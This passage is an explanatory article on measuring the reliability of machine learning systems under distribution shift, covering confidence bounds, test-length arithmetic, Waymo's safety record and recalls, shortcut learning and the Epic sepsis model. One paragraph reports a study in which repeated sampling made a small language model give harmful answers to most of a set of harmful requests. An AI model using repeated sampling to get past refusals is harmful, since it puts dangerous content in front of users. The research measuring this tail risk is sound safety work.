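# High-confidence reliability of machine learning systems under distribution shift

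## What does high-confidence reliability mean, and why is average accuracy not enough?

A technical system has high-confidence reliability when there is good evidence that its failure probability is below a stated, usually very small, limit under stated conditions. The failure probability is the chance that one use of the system ends in a defined failure. Engineers developed this standard for hardware and then for software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. Researchers now apply it to machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

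Developers usually judge a machine learning system by its average accuracy, which is the share of test examples it gets right, measured on examples not used in training. This figure is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show which cases a system gets wrong, how much harm the errors do, or how uncertain the figure is. It may also stop being accurate after release because of distribution shift, a difference between the probability distribution of the test data and that of the data the system receives in use.

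### What a reliability claim contains

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) turn this into a "reliability triangle" made up of a definition of failure, an operational envelope (the operating conditions) and documented evidence. To claim reliability is then to state, on specified evidence, that a defined failure occurs with at most a given probability under specified operating conditions.

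Defining failure is easy for a program that labels photographs and hard for most others. Pan and colleagues count privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools as failures even when the final answer is correct. They count a system as successful when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. Scoring only the final answers in the same records would give a different failure probability. The result also depends on who judges each outcome. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that human raters disagree, and that language models (the systems behind chatbots) tend to favour longer answers and their own output when they act as judges. The measured failure rate may therefore change because of the judge, even if the system behaves the same way.

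The operating conditions are the inputs, users, tools and surroundings for which the claim is made, together with how often each occurs. The frequencies matter because a failure probability is a weighted sum, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives in this form:

failure probability = Σₓ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the system gets x wrong and 0 if it does not. Two people can run the same program and face different failure probabilities because they give it different inputs. For the same reason, the number of known faults is a poor measure of reliability. Zhao cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Repairing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures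 a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

What a test shows about reliability depends on why the testers chose their cases. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which uses difficult or suspicious cases to find failures, from acceptance testing, which imitates real use to estimate how often failures will occur. Many public benchmarks are closer to debug testing. Their designers pick hard tasks, so an ordinary user may see fewer errors than the score suggests, or more if that user's work falls where the system is weak. A score can also represent two different quantities. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on the statistics of AI evaluation, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark holds only a sample of that population.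 Neither quantity describes accuracy on a particular user's mix of tasks unless someone shows that the questions resemble it.

According to Pan and colleagues, evidence of reliability holds only while conditions remain materially unchanged, and a new model version, prompt or tool can be enough to require new tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that changes in the surrounding software, data and user behaviour also alter the operating conditions of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. For these agents, Pan and colleagues would measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as well as task success.

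### Failure probability and confidence

Zhao gives a sample claim for a customer-support assistant. The operator accepts a version for billing disputes only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a severe failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The claim is complete in form because it includes the users, the unit of use, the severity and the statistical test. Its numbers are hypothetical, and limits in aviation are many orders of magnitude lower for the most serious failures.

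In this claim, 2.5% is the upper limit on the service's failure probability, and 95% is the confidence level of the assessment. If testers repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh data, at least 95% of the bounds they computed would be true. This does not mean that the assistant succeeds 95% of the time. Statisticians write the confidence level as 1 − δ, so δ is 0.05 here.

A system with no severe failures has an observed failure rate of zero whether it was tested on ten conversations or ten thousand, but only the ten thousand could support an upper limit of 2.5% on its true failure rate. More data reduce only the uncertainty that comes from having a small sample. As Zhao stresses, they do not correct an unrepresentative mix of cases, a biased judge or a false assumption that the observations are independent.

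### Average, worst-group, tail and worst-case performance

Suppose systems A and B are both 99% accurate. A has a 1% chance of error on every case. B always fails on one subgroup, which makes up 1% of cases, and is always right on the rest. A test set that matches these proportions gives both systems the same score. If the subgroup grows to 20% of cases, perhaps because a hospital starts to serve a different district, A's accuracy stays at 99% but B's falls to 80%, even though neither system has changed.

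Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group the system handles worst, reveals B's weakness. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes average accuracy by weighting each group by its size in the training data, so a small group can have almost no effect on the result. However, worst-group accuracy can only be measured if someone specifies the groups beforehand.

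Tail measures avoid this. They rank all cases by expected loss and average over the worst fraction, which captures tail risk, the risk from rare and severe outcomes. The common choice is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines it as

CVaR_α = E[loss | loss ≥ q_α]

where q_α is the α-quantile, the level at or below which a share α of the losses lie. With α = 0.9, the formula gives the average loss on the hardest 10% of tasks. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) lets α stand for the size of the tail instead, which makes the link to the other measures easy to see: a tail of 100% gives the ordinary average, and as the tail shrinks towards zero the measure approaches the worst case, the loss on the single worst input.

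| Error rate | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, subgroup at 1% of cases | 1% | 1% |
| Worst group | 1% | 100% |
| Hardest 10% of cases | 1% | 10% |
| Worst-case input | 1% | 100% |
| Average, subgroup at 20% of cases | 1% | 20% |

Real systems show milder versions of the same contrast. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested language models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on yes/no questions about short passages and 55.2% on multiple-choice questions at high-school level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If the share of multiple-choice questions rose from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's average accuracy would fall from about 87% to 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from about 89% to 85%. These mixes are hypothetical, not based on user data, but the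 scores show that two systems with nearly equal accuracy on one kind of task can lose very different amounts of accuracy when the mix of tasks changes.

Accuracy can mislead inside a subgroup too. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a subgroup of men with a high body mass index in which a clinical model had an accuracy of 0.89 but a sensitivity of 0.10, meaning it found only about one in ten true cases. Accuracy was still high because most patients in the subgroup did not have the condition, and the model was usually right about them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider pattern hidden stratification and gives the example of an imaging model whose high overall accuracy hides its failure to detect a rare but aggressive cancer.

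How much a tail measure adds in practice varies. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three language models judge eleven models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts, and compared each model's average risk with its risk on the worst 5% of prompts. They report in the abstract that models with similar average risk differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results table has no such pair. Gemini 1.5 Pro has an average of 0.46 and a tail score of 3.50, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an average of 0.45 and a tail score of 3.78. They are the only neighbours in the ranking that swap places when models are ranked by tail risk instead of average risk. On these prompts, the average ranked the models fairly well but was a poor guide to how bad their worst answers were.

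### Severity

None of these error rates separates a slip from a disaster. An awkward phrase and materially wrong advice, to take Zhao's examples, both count as one failure unless the claim grades them. Pan and colleagues propose a simple measure of risk:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

A system that fails once in 100 uses, with a severity of 1 per failure, has an expected severity of 0.01 per use. One that fails once in 10,000 uses, with a severity of 1,000 per failure, has an expected severity of 0.1 per use, which is ten times as high even though it fails a hundredth as often. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic, and safe but unreliable if it often stops working in a harmless way. But expected severity is also an average. Pan and colleagues expect severity to be heavy-tailed for AI agents,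 with many benign failures and a few catastrophic ones. A modest sample can easily contain none of the catastrophic failures.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on a benchmark built from real requests by physicians for specialist advice. Specialists rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if someone had followed it directly, even though such models score well on tests of medical knowledge. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Checking only whether each recommendation is correct would miss these errors.

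### Scale

A failure probability that sounds negligible for one use may not be negligible for a whole service. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability of failure per use, p, is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 10,000 uses, 63% over a million, and 95% over three million. The expected number of failures in a million uses is exactly one, but the chance of at least one is 63% because some runs of a million contain several failures and others contain none. To keep the chance of any failure in a million uses down to 1%, p must be about one in a hundred million. A system with 99% accuracy has a 63% chance of at least one failure in only 100 uses.

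*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by putting 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When the model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one.

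The formula assumes that failures are independent, and system B violates that assumption. B fails every time for people in the subgroup, so trying again doesn't help them, and it never fails for anyone else.

### Kinds of distribution shift

We can factor the joint distribution P(X, Y) of the input X and the right answer Y as either P(Y | X) P(X) or P(X | Y) P(Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

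- **Covariate shift** changes P(X), the inputs that occur, while P(Y | X) stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that developers trained on daytime images and then use at night. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian, but the pictures are darker. The growth of B's subgroup is also a covariate shift.
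- **Label shift** changes P(Y), how common each answer is, while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses a pneumonia outbreak: the disease causes the same symptoms as before, but more patients have it. If a model misses a tenth of true cases and the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 1% to 20%, it misses twenty times as many people with no loss of sensitivity.
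- **Concept shift** changes P(Y | X), the right answer for a given input, while P(X) stays the same. Suppose that a company lowers the limit for meal expenses from $50 to $40. The same claims arrive, but a program trained under the old rule now approves some that it should refuse.

Concept shift is perhaps the hardest to adapt to, according to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, because P(Y | X) is what a predictive model learns. It can also go unnoticed by an operator who watches only the incoming expense claims, because the problem shows up only when predictions are checked against new correct answers.

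### Measuring the size of a shift

Several of the guarantees that researchers have proved for machine learning need a number for how far two distributions lie apart. A common choice is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions P and Q give to any one event E:

TV(P, Q) = max over E of |P(E) − Q(E)|

The total variation distance between two distributions runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never produce the same outcome. With only two outcomes, it is the difference in the probability of either one, so if a case belongs to B's subgroup with probability 0.01 in testing and 0.20 in use, the distance is 0.19. Measuring concept shift requires comparing distributions of inputs paired with their correct answers. Suppose the correct decision changes for the tenth of expense claims that lie between $40 and $50, while the mix of claims stays the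 same. The distance between the old and new distributions of claims is then 0, but the distance between the distributions of claims paired with correct decisions is 0.10.

Because failure is an event, its probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance. B reaches this limit, with its failure rate rising 19 percentage points from 1% to 20%. A's failure rate does not change under the same shift, so the distance alone tells us only how large the change could be. When the failure probability is very small, even a small shift could multiply it many times. A system that fails once in a million uses in testing could fail about once in a thousand after a shift of 0.001.

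## How much testing does a low failure rate require?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million uses without a failure. A short calculation gives this figure and also shows why some reliability targets are impractical to test.

### Testing without a failure

If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers make n large enough that a system exactly at the limit p would have only a small chance, δ, of getting through without a failure:

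(1 − p)ⁿ = δ

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / p

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 failure-free uses. Showing that it is below one in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand machines. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes the test about 50% longer, while lowering the failure limit tenfold makes it ten times as long.

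A good system can still fail such a test. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 uses, a system that averages one in 100,000 is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 uses.

### Testing when some failures occur

For tests with failures, statisticians use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If testers see k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

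Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ, the failure-free formula. The bound is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when failures are few. For a limit of one in 10,000 at 95% confidence, it gives these test lengths:

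| Failures seen | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they plan 30,000 trials but extend the test to 47,400 after seeing one failure, a system exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that nobody changes the system during the test.

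### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Aviation regulators limit failures that could destroy an airliner to roughly one in a billion hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can establish such a low rate for software by testing, because the tests would take too long. They also rejected two alternatives. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as developers repair faults, but predicting gaps of a billion hours would also require impractically long tests. Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote would help if the programs failed independently, but experiments had shown that different programmers make overlapping mistakes, and measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as testing a single program.

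Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If an assessor starts with no view about the failure rate (a uniform prior) and sees t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t / (t + s). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give only an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion requires a billion failure-free hours or very strong evidence from other sources.

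*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that airliners nevertheless enter service after perhaps 1,000 test flights, though an aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime. It argues that regulators need confidence only in the first six months of operation by a small fleet. If no failures occur, that record becomes evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. The scheme depends on a prior belief that the software may contain no faults, based on how engineers developed and checked it. Most of the evidence also comes from flights with passengers on board. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since developed a version for driverless cars that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead.

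### The RAND estimate for driverless cars

Driverless cars have a less extreme target because they are compared with human drivers. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, estimated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

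Showing an improvement takes much longer. For cars with a fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars more than 220 years. The cars would cause around 43 deaths over that distance. The distance is so long because it takes a lot of data to distinguish 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from the human rate of 1.09.

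### Adding evidence from before the test

The RAND calculation does not account for how engineers designed the car or what they checked beforehand. Bayesian methods can include this information in a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which is then updated with the test results. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who chooses a prior for convenience may make the answer too optimistic without knowing it.

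Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a cautious variant called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for instance 90% confidence that the car has met an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the claim. For a test without failures, this worst prior puts probability θ, the assessor's confidence, exactly on the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ at the limit p, where an unacceptable car is hardest to detect. Solving for the number of failure-free miles needed to reach confidence c gives

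n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate and ε is a hundred times lower, an assessor who is 90% sure that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles of testing instead of 275 million. An assessor who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The requirement equals 275 million miles when prior confidence is just under 50%. At 95%, the formula gives zero because the assessor already believes the claim as strongly as the test requires.

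The reduction in testing is therefore only as well justified as θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by ordinary methods, such as one that stops the car. Even so, it is a lot to ask a regulator to accept, before any road testing, 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however far the car drives without a failure, because the stated belief gives no support for anything better.

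Under conservative Bayesian inference, a failure during testing greatly increases the mileage required. After one death, claiming a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles requires 3.88 billion miles with 90% prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The 95% in the RAND figure is a confidence level, which describes the test procedure, while the Bayesian 95% is the assessor's probability that this particular car is good enough. Conservative Bayesian inference gives assessors a disciplined way to use other evidence, but it doesn't overturn the 1993 conclusion, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

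### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the RAND distance, which assumes that nobody died. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes. It says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in them, and includes deaths in a category called "serious injury or worse". The 2013 rate implies about three deaths over that distance. With no deaths, the exact upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. With one death it would be 1.75, and with two it would be 2.32. So the mileage alone cannot establish that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

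The comparison is rough because the RAND figure covers deaths on all American roads, while Waymo compares crash rates on surface streets in five urban areas.

The same miles are much more informative about serious injuries, which are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, or 55 fewer than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58. A 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99% if we treat the human rate as known exactly. Waymo calculates its own intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method, which puts bounds on Waymo's share of all crashes in the two groups combined. That share depends on the ratio of the two crash rates, so its bounds can be converted into bounds on the reduction.

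How much the figure means also depends on the human benchmark. Waymo bases it on police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It adjusts the rate for all injury crashes to include the roughly one third that people don't report to the police, but doesn't adjust the rate for serious injuries, which may make the human record look better than it is. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so it represents the traffic around Waymo's cars rather than a careful driver in a new car. As a partial check on this last point, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of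 vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models.

Outside researchers also found an advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the 82% on Waymo's own page. The difference in police-reportable crashes varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge from written reports which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they counted only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes. IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles,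 so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

### Repeated failures in rare situations

During the period of this record, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke one of the strictest American traffic rules by failing to stay stopped for school buses with flashing red lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall in December. It stated in the filing that it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and knew of 12 citations and no collisions (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

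Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers in these encounters, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, is examining other incidents from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the remedy worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had reported the repair complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

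Closed freeway lanes followed the same pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. Some missed signs for closed ramps, and others drove between the cones. Waymo had new software on every driverless vehicle by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

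On 19 November, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, over closed lanes, without a finished remedy. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It filed another recall the same day, over police hand signals at intersections, after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had completed that recall's software update on 6 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an earlier recall of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road.

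These failures are compatible with 95% fewer serious crashes. As with system B and its small subgroup, a car could mishandle every closed lane it encountered with little effect on its overall rate. The headline comparison would also omit most of these incidents, because most of the violations at school buses and in closed lanes caused no crash, and because its benchmark excludes freeways.

To test a claim about how a car behaves around school buses, the operator has to count the car's encounters with school buses. Suppose that a car meets a stopped bus once every 10,000 miles. To show that it passes illegally in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, the operator needs 3,000 encounters without a violation, or about 30 million miles of driving. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could collect that many encounters within months, provided that the software stays the same and someone checks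 every encounter.

The freeway filing also casts doubt on the assumption of independence. The 13 entries fell on three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same road closure, so five cars passing through one closure provide much weaker evidence than five cars passing through five different closures.

### What old miles prove after an update or a move

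Waymo's total combines miles from many software versions. The company defends this as normal practice in road-safety research, since splitting the miles would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison. The total is good evidence about what the service has done so far, but it is less certain to apply to the next version. For example, according to the NHTSA filing, the school-bus fault appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, so no distance driven with earlier versions could have revealed it. That release changed how the cars predict the movements of other road users, and a car waiting behind a bus could then determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

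The strictest response is to restart testing with each release. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software, so every version needs some road testing of its own. After a failure and a repair, though, restarting the count can be too generous, because it discards the failure even though the repair may not have worked. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing. The incidents after Waymo's school-bus update illustrate the risk of assuming that a repair worked.

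Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise between discarding the old miles and counting them in full. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version, or the same car in a new city, is no worse than before. If φ is 100%, old and new miles count equally, and the 69 million miles of the earlier example are enough without any new driving. At 99%, their formula requires about 93 million old miles. At 80%, it requires at least 160 million new miles however long the old record is, because the old version may have been nearly perfect and the new one may not be, and more miles with the old version cannot rule that out. Beyond a certain point, more old miles even count against the new version, because they make it more likely that the old one was exceptionally good and that the change made things worse.

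*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a smaller example in which a car tested in winter then drives in the same city in summer. Hazardous situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones, and each additional one helps less. The car also moves from harder conditions to easier ones, and in the opposite direction the assessor would have little reason to believe that the new setting is no worse.

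Waymo's rate of common crashes has stayed fairly consistent from city to city. The benchmark rate for crashes with any injury ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas. This is some reason to expect similar results in similar cities. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide hardly any evidence about driving in a city that does.

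## How do models fail when the data change, and can the loss be predicted?

Whether a car tested only in mild weather can handle snow depends on what its model learned from the training data. That learning can go wrong in at least three ways, and a test on data like the training data can miss all of them.

### Shortcuts that stop working

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but not in deployment. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink markings in the photographs. Doctors had drawn them around the lesions they judged cancerous.

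The ink in those photographs is useful evidence. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, so the most accurate model for this dataset has to use their marks. A test set from the same source contains the same marks, so using them also improves the model's test score. Relying on the marks becomes a problem when a clinic runs the model before any doctor has examined the patient, because the ink is then missing.

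### Rare groups that become common

A model can also fail more often without anything new appearing in its inputs, if a subgroup it handles badly becomes more common, as happened with system B. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with shifts from real applications, reports that a model identifying land use from satellite images was right for 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Its accuracy would be 53% with nine American images for every African one, and 35% with the proportions reversed.

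An operator who knows the error rate in each group can calculate this loss in advance if those rates stay the same. But the operator has no error rate for a group that was absent from the test data. In one WILDS task, for instance, a model learns to find tumours on tissue slides from some hospitals and is then applied to slides from another hospital.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 a day with a D of 4 days gives growth of 0.25 a day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. But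 the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected, and the second with about 36%.

Neural networks have millions of such undetermined quantities. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. On ordinary images, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a model's score on ordinary images did not help predict its score on pixelated ones. A larger classifier, pre-trained on far more images, did much better on pixelated images (55.5%), but its accuracy on them still varied several times as much as its accuracy on ordinary images.

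In the same study, ten versions of a system meant to detect diabetic eye disease in clinics also performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras, but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The comparison used only 287 images from the new camera type, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

With this kind of failure, developers don't have to choose between accuracy on the training data and good behaviour in use, as they do when a model relies on ink marks. Some of the 50 classifiers handled pixelation better than others without being less accurate on ordinary images, but the usual test couldn't identify them. So if one trained model passes a stress test, that is weak evidence that a retrained copy would pass, even if the developers changed nothing on purpose.

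### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software manages patient records at more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of it in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had computed a risk score every 15 minutes during these stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

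The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

Distribution shift explains only part of the gap, because Epic and the researchers also defined failure differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, while the researchers used a definition closer to the federal health agencies'. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis but had answered a less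 useful question.

There was also a probable shortcut. The model's inputs included treatments such as antibiotics, which doctors order once they suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured its AUROC over 77,582 stays at the same hospital:

| Scores included | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 |
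| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

So the model did no better than guessing before anyone had acted. Part of the decline may be because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay, but that is also when an alert is most useful.

The Epic sepsis model performed differently at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts jumped when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients. *A Systematic Review and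 Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pools three outside studies and gives an average AUROC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was higher than the original's on the same patients (0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84), but the differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of cases, one system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a threshold copied from one to the other would have produced far too many alerts or far too few. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. More than 100 health care organisations were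 still using the original version in August 2025.

### How large the losses are

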